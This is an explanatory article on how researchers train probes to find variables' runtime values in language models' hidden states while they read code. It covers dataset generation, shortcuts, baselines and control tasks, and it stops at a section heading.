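# Probing language models for runtime variable values during code reading

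## What it means to find a variable's value inside a model

A runtime value is the value a variable holds at a given moment while a program runs. A language model receives the program only as text and does not run it, but to predict the program's output, it often has to work out values the text doesn't state. To study how the model processes code, researchers look for these values inside it by training small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers it computes as it processes the program.

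Take a program of four lines:

```
a = 2
b = a + 3
a = b - 1
#a:
```

The last line is a query, and the right continuation is the current value of `a`. Running the three assignments gives this record:

| After line | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | not yet assigned |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each row is a program state, which *TRACED* (Ding, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) defines as the values of all variables in scope at one step of execution. The paper compares it to the table of values that a debugger shows when it pauses a program. The rows in order make up the execution trace. `a` holds two different values during the run, so "the value of `a`" is ambiguous unless the step is given. `b` is 5 from line 2 onward, although the character 5 occurs nowhere in the program. If a model answers the query with 4, we can ask whether the 5 is anywhere in the model and, if so, where.

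### Where a value could sit

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

A layer adds to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the new hidden state as the old one plus the output of two components, attention and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention gathers information from other token positions, and the MLP transforms the vector at each position by itself. In the example, attention could bring the 2 from line 1 to the end of line 2, and an MLP could combine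 it with the 3 and add a representation of 5 to the vector there.

Attention in these models uses a mask that sets the weight of every later token to zero, a step that *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) spells out for a model with a single layer. A hidden state therefore depends only on its own token and the tokens to its left. Line 3 of the program overwrites the old value of `a` in computer memory, but it leaves the transformer's hidden states over line 1 unchanged.

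A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and yields one next-token prediction. The model multiplies the last token's hidden state after the last layer by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, so many probes read hidden states at that position, including those in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026).

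Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers on programs much like the one above, with one token per character and 512 numbers in each hidden state. A model of that size would turn the four lines (19 characters, leaving out spaces and counting line breaks) into 228 hidden states. The 5 could be in any of them from the character `3` in line 2 onward, which leaves 11 positions and 132 hidden states to search. It could also be in none of them, because subtracting 1 from `a + 3` is the same as adding 2 to `a`, so a model could get from 2 to 4 without computing the 5.

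### What a probe measures

To look for `b`, a researcher generates thousands of programs of the same shape with different numbers and runs each one to get the true value. The researcher then feeds the programs to the model and saves the hidden state at one chosen position and layer. Next, the researcher trains a probe to predict the true value from the saved hidden state, leaving the model unchanged, and measures the probe's accuracy on programs that were not used to train it. If `b` is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. If the probe is right 95 percent of the time, something in the hidden state varies with `b` in a regular way.

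Most probes are linear, meaning they use only weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, so they can do little calculation of their own. Barez and colleagues take a high score as evidence that the information is present in the hidden state. A low score is harder to interpret because the information may be missing, it may be at another position that nobody probed, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

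A variable's runtime value changes with the input and with the step, unlike its role in the code, such as holding the largest item seen so far. A role is the same on every run, and a reader can often work it out from the surrounding text alone. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports on probes for these roles, which reached an average precision of 0.90, where a constant score would give 0.50. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark for code reasoning, uses "probe" differently, to mean a question put to the model about an intermediate value, with no classifier involved.

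### Decoded, computed, used

A high probe score shows only that a probe can decode the variable's value. To conclude that the model runs the program internally, we also need separate evidence that the model computed the value and that it uses the value.

If the hidden state at the end of line 2 contains the 2, the 3 and the plus sign but not the sum, a probe trained on the correct sums may learn to do the addition itself. Even a linear probe can do this if the hidden state encodes both numbers by their size, because addition is a weighted sum. A high score that arises because the probe memorised or calculated the value is called probe leakage.

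The value may also simply appear in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran real Python solutions to short programming tasks, recorded the final value of a variable, and trained probes to recover it from four code models. On three of the models, the probes were 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among all ten possible values. But guessing only among the values visible in the prompt is right about 31 percent of the time, and the probes were 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as that, which is no clear gain. The probes may therefore have picked up numbers already in the prompt, so the result is not evidence that the models executed the code.

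Showing that a model uses a value requires an intervention. Researchers delete the information from the hidden state, or swap in a hidden state from another run (activation patching), and check whether the output changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with two-layer transformers that they had trained to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could decode how deeply nested each position was, but deleting that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. The probe alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong mechanism, although further interventions suggested that attention does use some of the nesting-depth information to pick out the partner.

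Hidden states can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little about that answer from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such states in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where swapping them flips the answer. Conversely, a probe can find the right answer in a model's hidden state when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, lists of names and tasks and then asked for one person's task. On the trials that the fully trained model got wrong, a probe found the right task 95 percent of the time, against 17 percent for guessing among the tasks listed. The tasks were in the prompt, so the result concerns retrieval, not calculation.

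### Reading order and execution order

In the four-line program the order of the text is the order of execution. Most real code is not like that.

```
y = 1
for i in range(1, 5):
    y = y * i
```

The third line runs four times, setting `y` to 1, 2, 6 and then 24. The line appears only once in the text, so the model has one set of hidden states for it, but a researcher might look for any of the four runtime values. Ding and colleagues met this problem with a similar factorial program in C. They deliberately simplified the data by keeping only the values from the last time each line ran, which gives 24 for the loop body and drops the intermediate products. This suits a study of what programs return, but not a study of whether a model goes through the iterations. A model that predicts 24 might carry out the multiplications one after another in successive layers, or it might recognise a factorial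 and recall the answer.

Functions raise a different difficulty. Suppose a program defines `def f(x): return x + 3` and calls `f(2)` some lines later. While the model reads the body, `x` has no value, so the hidden states there cannot contain the result, 5. The model does not revise those states when it reaches the call, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. If the model computes the 5, it must do so at the call or afterwards, using attention to retrieve what it needs from the definition. A probe on the function body would therefore not find the 5, however well the model handles functions.

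Some lines never run. If `x` is 4, an assignment under `if x < 0` has no effect, so there is no value after that line to probe for. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests models separately on whether a statement runs, what value a variable has after it, which statement runs next and what the program outputs. Researchers running a probing study have to settle the same questions before they can label a hidden state correctly.

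### Answering at once and writing the steps out

A model can answer the query in the four-line program in two ways. It can produce 4 as its next token, in which case it has to do all the work in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Or it can use written execution, where it first writes "b = 5" and then "a = 4", as in a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Each token it writes becomes part of its input and gets its own forward pass, so later tokens can attend directly to the written 5. Finding the 5 in a hidden state is then much less surprising.

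In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, small chains of sums such as `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?`. They trained probes for the variables' values at every token and layer. Over the problem text, the best probe for `B` reached 50.5 percent accuracy and the best one for `A` only 17.9 percent. Over the steps that the model wrote out, the best probes for both variables reached at least 97 percent. However, the prompt included three worked examples with the steps spelled out, so the model didn't need to compute the answer before writing its own steps. The low scores may therefore understate what it can compute while reading the problem.

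Models can do some multi-step calculations without writing out the steps. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved more than half of the five-step addition and subtraction problems when it had to answer immediately. Models of about 7 billion parameters could hardly solve multi-step problems this way without special training. Researchers who claim that a model "tracks" a variable therefore need to specify whether it was writing out its steps.

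### From training signal to probing target

Researchers in this field first used runtime values as training data. Ding and colleagues trained TRACED, a 12-layer transformer, on source code together with program inputs and execution traces. They sorted the recorded values into 30 broad categories, such as "positive large" for any integer above 10,000. Training with traces improved prediction of runtime values by a relative 25.2 percent over training on code text alone. Unlike the models described above, TRACED attends in both directions, and it was explicitly trained to predict the values. Its results therefore don't show whether a model trained only to predict the next token would learn to represent such values on its own.

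Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program was preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the run, but the training text never showed the states in between. They then trained probes to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it from the model's hidden states as it wrote new programs. Linear probes scored 63 percent and small nonlinear ones up to 82 percent. To test whether the probes, rather than the model, were interpreting the programs, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes on the same hidden states, and the scores fell. The programs had no variables, loops or branches, and the model was writing code rather than reading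 it.

Wu and colleagues introduced variables by using Python-like programs. Each program consists of 16 assignments and a query, with chains of up to four assignments between the queried variable and its number, and their model answers more than 99.9 percent of them correctly. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead studied models trained on ordinary code and text. They wrote pairs of short Python programs that compute the same result, one with a loop and one with the same steps listed in sequence, and probed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B layer by layer for the answer. They also applied their method to fifteen other models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. All of these models are open. Outside researchers need open models because a probe requires the hidden states, and companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text.

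## Building the test programs and recording the true values

To build the dataset for training and testing a probe, a researcher generates programs, runs them, saves the values, filters out unsuitable programs, and splits the rest into training and test sets. The choices at each step affect what a high probe score means, because a model or a probe can use any pattern in the programs that reveals the answer.

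### From generator to data split

A generator can build programs from a grammar, which is a set of rules for what each line may contain. Wu and colleagues use a very small grammar that produces sixteen lines, each assigning a digit or another variable, followed by a query. A grammar produces varied programs but rarely two that differ in only one respect. Templates, which are programs with blanks for the names and numbers, are better for producing such pairs. Kudo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use them. Programs from one template share a layout, so a probe can read the same position in all of them, but the model may learn the layout too. Code that people wrote for other purposes is more realistic, but researchers have little control over what clues its text contains. In the Python solutions that Ravulapalli and Chadha used, the answer was often visible in the prompt.

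If the programs only copy digits, the generator can work out each value as it writes the line. If they contain loops or function calls, running them and recording the values is safer. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, do this with `sys.settrace`, a Python feature that debuggers also use. The researcher supplies a function, and Python calls it whenever execution reaches a new line, enters or leaves a function, or hits an error. Each call passes the local variables and their current values to the researcher's function.

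The timing of these records is easy to get wrong. In *CWM* (2025), which describes a language model trained on traces of more than 120 million Python functions, the records show the local variables immediately before each line runs. If the assignments `a = 2`, `b = a + 3` and `a = b - 1` sit inside a function, such a recording looks like this:

| Record | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Before line 1 | not yet assigned | not yet assigned |
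| Before line 2 | 2 | not yet assigned |
| Before line 3 | 2 | 5 |
| On leaving the function | 4 | 5 |

Line 2 assigns 5 to `b`, but the 5 first appears in the record for line 3. Labeling each line with its own record will therefore train the probe on values from one step too early, and keeping only the line records will lose the final value of `a`.

Another way to record the values is to add print statements to the program. For *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a language model inserted 15 to 25 such statements into each file, in 14 programming languages. This also works in languages without a tool like `sys.settrace`, but in a probing study, researchers would have to remove the statements before giving the program to the model being probed.

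For each program in their CUE-Bench dataset, Chen and colleagues save the text, the name of the result variable, its final value and the difficulty settings. Studying intermediate values also requires saving the value after every step, along with the line and, inside a loop, the iteration.

Filtering removes programs that crash, run too long or behave differently from one run to the next. *CodeAlchemy* runs each file three times with the same random seeds to detect differences between runs, and *CWM* dropped contest-solution traces that had more than 10,000 line records. Researchers can also discard programs whose answer falls outside a chosen range, or programs of a type that would otherwise be too common. Generating programs at random and keeping only those that meet the criteria is called rejection sampling.

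The training and test sets should be split by program. Each program yields a hidden state at every layer, and if some of these are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the program. Chen and colleagues therefore keep all of a program's hidden states in the same set. Kudo and colleagues also ensure that no equation, such as `1 + 2`, occurs in both sets. Wu and colleagues trained their own model, so they had to check whether the model itself was memorising. When they withheld 10 percent of the combinations of variable and number from its training data, it learned the task about as well as it had with all of them.

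### Three datasets

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs, using the 26 letters as variable names and the digits 0 to 9 as values. A shortened example:

```
k = 2
p = 7
m = k
r = p
t = m
q = m
#q:
```

To answer, a model has to trace `q` to `m`, `m` to `k` and `k` to 2. The program has a referential depth of 3 because this chain contains three assignments. Depths in the dataset range from 1 to 4. The remaining lines are distractors. The line `t = m` branches off the chain that leads to the answer, and `p` and `r` form a separate chain. The programs contain no arithmetic, so the answer is always one of the digits in the text.

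Once there are variables to copy, each new line has a 30 percent chance of assigning a digit and a 70 percent chance of copying a variable. When choosing what to copy, the generator weights each chain by the cube of its length. With chains of length 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 8 and 27, so a copy extends the longest chain 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent under an even choice. The generator picks the queried variable with the same weights, and rejection sampling then balances the four depths. Cubing is meant to put several long chains into each program, because in early experiments with simpler sampling, models could find the answer by picking the longest chain, whatever the query was.

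Kudo and colleagues use equations instead of runnable programs. An equation may mention a variable before its definition, which would crash in Python but lets the researchers vary the order in which a model reads the information. They define five levels:

| Level | Example | Steps | Stack | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ?` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | `A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ?` | 2 | 0 | 0 |
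| 3 | `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?` | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?` | 3 | 2 | 0 |

"Steps" is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. "Stack" is the number of variables that a reader going from left to right can't resolve when first reading them. Levels 2 and 3 contain the same calculation in a different order, and Level 4 adds an irrelevant equation to Level 3. Levels 3 and 5 are harder to compare because both steps and stack increase between them.

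Each level has 10,000 problems for training probes and 2,000 for testing them. Within a level, only the names, digits and operators change, so Kudo and colleagues can train a separate probe for every token position. This also means the distractor at Level 4 is always the third equation. As they point out, a model can infer from the worked examples in the prompt that it never needs that equation. We therefore can't tell from a low probe score for `C` whether the model would skip an irrelevant variable in a less predictable program.

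CUE-Bench consists of real Python and covers more of the language. It has six families of programs:

- Value Tracking passes a value through functions, containers or methods without changing it.
- Computing applies two to four arithmetic steps.
- Conditional selects a branch.
- Function Call calculates across one to three levels of nested functions.
- Loop repeats an update two to four times.
- Loop-unrolled writes the same updates out as separate lines.

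Each family has three settings with three options each, which makes 27 configurations. With 150 programs per configuration, each family has 4,050 programs, for a total of 24,300. Every program ends with a comment that prompts for the value of one variable and stops just before the answer, so the probe always reads the last token.

The two loop families form matched pairs. This pair follows the pattern of one that Chen and colleagues print, with different names and numbers:

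```
def run(n, p, q):
    u = p
    v = q
    for i in range(n):
        u, v = v, u + 1
    return u
out = run(3, 5, 1)
```

```
def run():
    u = 5
    v = 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    return u
out = run()
```

In both versions the pair (`u`, `v`) starts at (5, 1) and becomes (1, 6), (6, 2) and then (2, 7), and the result is 2. The arithmetic therefore can't explain why a model does better on one version. The loop may not be the only cause, though, because the first version also takes the starting values as arguments, while the second has them written inside the function.

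### Measures of difficulty

The three datasets make programs harder in different ways, and the papers don't all mean the same thing by "depth". Program length is the number of lines in the text. The number of updates is how many times an operation changes the value during the run. Referential depth is the number of assignments between the queried variable and a constant. Call depth is the largest number of function calls in progress at once. Beck and colleagues work it out from the order of the call and return records.

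This program has all four:

```
def inc(x):
    return x + 1
a = 2
b = a
for i in range(3):
    b = inc(b)
c = b
#c:
```

It has seven lines before the query. The loop changes `b` three times, from 2 to 5. Going back from `c`, we pass `c = b`, three rounds of `b = inc(b)`, `b = a` and `a = 2`, so the referential depth is 6. Wu and colleagues define referential depth for programs that only copy values, and counting the loop's assignment once per round extends their definition. The call depth is 1. Small edits to the program change these numbers separately:

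| Version | Length | Updates | Referential depth | Call depth | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Add an unused line, `d = 7` | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Add `e = c` and ask for `e` | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Change `range(3)` to `range(6)` | 7 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Write the loop out as three lines | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Make `inc` call a second function that adds the 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

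Changing `range(3)` to `range(6)` doubles the updates without lengthening the text. Call depth is harder to isolate because each extra level needs another function definition. When accuracy in the Function Call family falls as call depth rises, the longer text could be part of the reason. These numbers also don't measure how many steps a model has to take, since it could add 3 once instead of adding 1 three times.

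A model can handle one kind of difficulty in test programs and fail on another. Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, trained transformers with about 154 million parameters to write out complete execution traces, then tested them on programs made harder in one way at a time. A standard version got 93 percent of traces entirely right on medium-length programs like those in training, and the same share when programs had 10 to 50 variables instead of at most ten. Its accuracy fell to 41 percent on programs with 41 to 60 lines instead of at most 40, and to 4 percent on traces of 172 to 300 steps instead of at most 103. These models wrote out every step, so the figures don't apply to a single forward pass.

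### Shortcuts that a generator leaves open

Wu and colleagues found that their model learned a shortcut before it learned to follow chains in general. For the first 800 training steps, its accuracy was about 12 percent, and it had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent, while the model mostly answered with the digit on line 1, or sometimes the digit on line 2, if there was one. It was right more than 90 percent of the time on programs whose answer was on line 1. It began to follow chains in general at about step 34,000, and accuracy rose to 99 percent.

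The early-line rule works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program, where more lines remain to extend them, and the generator prefers to extend and query long chains. The cubic weighting was added to block the longest-chain shortcut, but it probably made the early-line rule more effective.

The finished model is right on nearly every test program, yet it still uses the rule when the answer is on line 1. The test set doesn't show this because it comes from the same generator as the training set. When programs had fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, however, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on line 1 but stayed high if it was further down. For answers below the first two lines, the model could even follow chains of up to 13 assignments, more than three times the longest in training. A generator could weaken the shortcut by balancing the line on which the answer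 appears, as this one balances referential depth.

Uneven answer frequencies create a different shortcut. Suppose a generator adds two random digits and keeps only single-digit sums. Of the 55 ordered pairs that remain, ten add up to 9 and only one adds up to 0. A probe that always predicts 9 is right 18 percent of the time, although there are ten possible answers.

The answers may also be uneven in the equations of Kudo and colleagues. At Level 3, the best probe for `A` over the problem text scored 17.8 percent on five of the nine models they tested, including models from four developers. We would expect identical scores if the probes found nothing and always guessed the most common answer. The 17.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B would then be no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues also leave the answers in CUE-Bench uneven, but they publish the frequencies for each family. A fair baseline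 for each family is the share of its most common digit, which is higher than 10 percent.

The answer can also be visible in the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha argue that a test of computed values needs a value that the model produces internally, that shows up in its behaviour and that is absent from the prompt. In their example, a task about boxes whose contents change, probes recovered the contents as first stated 54 to 87 percent of the time, but the current contents at most 29 percent. Value Tracking programs and all of Wu and colleagues' programs have the answer in the text by design, so they can show that a model finds a value but not that it calculates one.

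### What single-digit answers gain and lose

All three datasets restrict answers to single digits. Each digit is one token in these models, so a model gives its whole answer in a single prediction. Every probe predicts one of the same ten digits, and researchers can compare layers and models without accounting for differences in how models split longer numbers into tokens.

Restricting values to single digits keeps programs small. A variable that starts at 1 can double only three times and stay in range, and loops in CUE-Bench run at most four times. The restriction also means that the answer often appears in the program by chance. If the answer is equally likely to be any digit, a program that mentions four different digits will contain the answer 40 percent of the time.

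Results for single digits may not hold for longer numbers. Chen and colleagues ran a pilot with 200 two-digit programs on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. As with single digits, a probe could decode the tens digit from an earlier layer than the model's remaining layers could. For the ones digit, the pattern depended on whether the model got the tens digit right, so the two digits are not independent tests.

### Choosing values in realistic code

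A run of an ordinary program can produce hundreds of intermediate values, so researchers have to choose which ones to ask about. *CoRE*, the benchmark that gives models its questions as text, started with 1,044 programming problems and used seven language models to write 7,308 solutions. It kept solutions that passed the tests, had enough branching and weren't too similar to each other. After a human check, 255 solutions to 60 problems remained. The researchers traced every variable in the code and had five language models write questions about the results. The questions cover arithmetic, compound conditions, variables that change over a long run, and turning points such as the end of a loop. Human experts then checked the questions and kept 243.

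Without a written chain of thought, GPT-5 predicted the output correctly for every solution and test case on about 85 percent of the problems, but it correctly answered only 19 percent of the questions about intermediate values. With a chain of thought, it correctly answered 65 percent of those questions. The researchers conclude that models often reach the right output without following the execution. However, they had asked for questions that combine several kinds of difficulty, so part of the gap may be because the questions were harder. A wrong answer in text also doesn't show that the value is missing from the model's hidden states. Testing that would require an open model and many more examples of each question, since 243 questions about different points in different programs are far too few to train a probe.

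## Training probes at chosen positions and layers

A probe needs thousands of examples because it has thousands of adjustable numbers. For a hidden state `h` with `d` numbers, a linear probe for a digit from 0 to 9 computes

```
p = softmax(W h + b)
```

`W` is a table of weights with ten rows and `d` columns, and `b` is a list of ten numbers. Multiplying a row of `W` by `h` and adding the matching entry in `b` gives the score for one digit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving ten probabilities that add up to 1. The probe's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

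Training adjusts `W` and `b` to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the true value. If all ten scores are equal, that probability is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. If the true digit's score is 3 and the other scores are 0, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37.

Kudo and colleagues train their probes by gradient descent, with 10,000 passes over 10,000 problems. Chen and colleagues use a standard solver with a penalty on large weights, and they add an eleventh class for programs whose answer has more than one digit. Without this class, a probe on an early layer would have to output a digit even if the hidden state contained no trace of one. They also checked that the low scores in early layers don't come from unfinished training. On arithmetic programs in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, probes on the deepest layers settled after about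 25 passes, while probes on the early layers stayed less accurate through all 200 passes.

### Separate probes or one for the whole state

Kudo and colleagues train a separate probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. Wu and colleagues instead train one probe per layer for the whole program state. It has 26 × 11 outputs, because each of the 26 letters can hold one of ten digits or be unassigned, and it reads the hidden state at every newline. Their programs have 67 tokens, and their model has 12 layers with 512 numbers per hidden state, so the two designs compare as follows:

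| Design | Number of probes | Parameters per probe | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per position, layer and variable | 67 × 12 × 26 = 20,904 | 11 × 512 + 11 = 5,643 | 118.0 million |
| One per layer for the whole state | 12 | 286 × 512 + 286 = 146,718 | 1.8 million |

The transformer itself has only 37.8 million parameters.

A linear probe for the whole state is equivalent to 26 one-variable probes, since each variable has its own rows in `W`. The reduction in parameters therefore comes from using the same probe at every position. Sharing also gives each probe sixteen training examples per program instead of one. But a shared probe works only if the model encodes a variable the same way on every line. If the model encodes `k` differently on lines 3 and 12, a shared probe might miss both encodings, even though separate probes could find them. Separate probes, however, need programs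 with a fixed layout.

### Where to read

In the program `a = 2`, `b = a + 3`, `a = b - 1`, `#a:`, there are four natural places to look for the 5 in `b`:

- **The `3` that ends line 2.** This is the first position where the model has all the information.
- **The newline after it.** Every statement ends with one, which makes it convenient for a shared probe, but the model may have no reason to put the value there.
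- **The `b` in line 3.** Here the value becomes useful for the next calculation.
- **The final colon.** The model has to produce the answer here, but the answer is 4, and it may no longer need the 5.

Wu and colleagues' probe worked poorly at newlines, recovering only 31 percent of the values of assigned variables even at the best layer. The model encoded the number one position earlier, in the tokens to the right of the equals signs. By swapping the hidden states at these tokens between programs, mainly in layers 6 to 9, they could change the model's answer. They then used linear classifiers to pick out ten components of these hidden states that encode the number. Swapping only those components changed the answer as intended 92 percent of the time.

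Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a similar effect in a three-layer transformer that takes six internal steps, represented as vectors instead of text, before it answers. The model computes `s = x1 * x2 + 1` and then the answer `s * x3 + 1`, both modulo 50. Probes could read `s` at all six steps. They couldn't read `x3` at any of them, but at the token where the model answers, they gave it a probability of about 0.85. The model apparently retrieves `x3` only when the calculation requires it.

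A value may also be spread over several positions, in which case no probe that reads a single hidden state would find it.

### Summarising the scores

Separate probes produce a score for every position and layer, which researchers then condense. Kudo and colleagues take the best layer at each token and report the first token where its accuracy exceeds a threshold:

```
t*(v) = min { t : max over layers l of acc(t, l, v) > 0.9 }
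```

They count tokens from the start of the model's written steps, so a negative `t*` means that the value was already readable in the problem text. They also repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95, and some of the results changed:

| Model, problem level and variable | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, Level 4, `A` | token 29, in `A = 1 + 5` | token 35, in `A = 6` | token 35, in `A = 6` |
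| Llama3.2-3B, Level 3, `A` | token 36, in `A = 6` | token 36, in `A = 6` | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Level 3, `B` | token 16, in `B = 5` | token 16, in `B = 5` | token 16, in `B = 5` |

At a threshold of 0.85, Llama3.1-8B appears to have worked out `A` one equation before it writes the result, but at 0.90 it appears to do so only in the equation that states the result. For Llama3.2-3B, raising the threshold to 0.95 changes the finding from the model representing `A` to never representing it. But this model solves only 93.15 percent of the Level 3 problems, and the best probe scores 93.2 percent, so the probe probably falls short because the model itself gets some answers wrong.

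The third row looks stable only because all three thresholds are high. The best probe for `B` reached 50.5 percent accuracy over the problem text, so a threshold of 0.5 would put the first appearance of `B` before the written steps and reverse the conclusion that the model computes it only while writing. An accuracy of 50 percent could mean that the model has worked out `B` in half the problems, or that it has partial information about `B` in all of them. Kudo and colleagues also plot the accuracy at every token, which avoids forcing a yes-or-no answer.

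Choosing the best layer or position also raises the score that luck alone can produce. For example, 400 probes that predict at random among ten equally common digits will average about 10 percent accuracy on 2,000 test programs, but the best of them will score about 12 percent if their errors are independent. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer or position on one set of programs and reporting its accuracy on another.

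For each program, Chen and colleagues record the first layer at which the probe gives the correct answer as their measure of Availability. On average across 16 models, this layer is 10 percent of the way through the network for programs that pass a value along unchanged and 19 percent for arithmetic.

This measure is more generous than accuracy at the best layer. On programs with function calls, the best layer's probe in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is right 72.2 percent of the time, but at least one layer's probe is right for 94.1 percent of programs. The answer may become readable at different layers in different programs, but some layers may also be right by luck. If 28 layers each guessed independently among ten digits, at least one would be right 95 percent of the time. The real chance is lower because probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors and the eleventh class further reduces lucky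 hits. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis counting a layer only if it began a run of two or three correct ones, and their main findings held. The exact layer at which the answer first becomes readable in any one program is still uncertain.

### Accuracy per variable and for the whole state

A prediction of the whole state counts as correct only if every variable is right. If a probe is right 95 percent of the time for each of 16 variables, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole state right 44 percent of the time. At 99 percent per variable, the figure is 85 percent.

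Wu and colleagues' newline probe got 30.87 percent of assigned variables right at its best layer, and 8.90 percent of whole states. They left unassigned variables out of the first figure because a probe that always predicts "unassigned" would be right for at least 67 percent of the letters over all 16 lines. After line 1, for example, 25 of the 26 letters have no value.

The whole-state figure also depends on which lines it covers. The state after line 1 contains one variable, while the state after line 16 can contain sixteen. If every newline counts equally, a probe that recovered only the states after line 1 would score 6.25 percent. Most of the 8.90 percent could therefore come from the first one or two lines, and accuracy broken down by line would show whether it does.

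The 30.87 percent accuracy should be compared with a stronger baseline than the 10 percent expected from guessing digits. About 70 percent of the lines copy another variable, so many variables in a program share a value. Always guessing the program's most common value would therefore be right well over 10 percent of the time, but the paper doesn't report how often.

### Baselines

The chance and most-common-answer baselines need no further training. For a shuffled-label baseline, the researcher randomly reassigns the true values among the programs and trains the probe again. This preserves how often each answer occurs but removes its connection to the program, so accuracy on new programs should fall to about the share of the most common answer or below. If it stays higher, the training and test sets probably overlap. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed for geographical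 knowledge, repeated the shuffling ten times and averaged the results. For numerical predictions, it divides the probe's error by the shuffled probe's error and subtracts the result from 1, so errors of 20 and 80 would give 0.75.

Control tasks measure how easily a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them in a study of parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

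| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Barez and colleagues point out that low selectivity means only that we can't tell what the probe relied on, and the information may still be present.

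For a line such as `b = a + 3`, a control task could assign a random digit to each pair of operands. If a probe learns to map 2 and 3 to 7 as easily as to 5, its accuracy on the true sums is little evidence that the model computed them. Kudo and colleagues split their data by equation, so memorising operand pairs doesn't help the probe, but the probe could still do the addition itself.

A shared probe can also guess a variable's value from the line number, since later lines have larger values in a program that counts upwards. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Success is more common at earlier positions, so the paper's control shuffles the labels only among hidden states from the same position. All 50 probes beat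 this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The same control would suit a probe shared across newlines.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probing method scored 74 percent on a control task with random tags, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the method was selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on such tasks.

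Another baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the input tokens, so a probe could probably find the 2 at the end of `a = 2` in them. If a probe finds a value equally well in the trained and untrained models, its success isn't evidence that training taught the model to track variables. Hewitt and Liang recommend using control tasks alongside such baselines because the two test different things.

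### How a model encodes numbers

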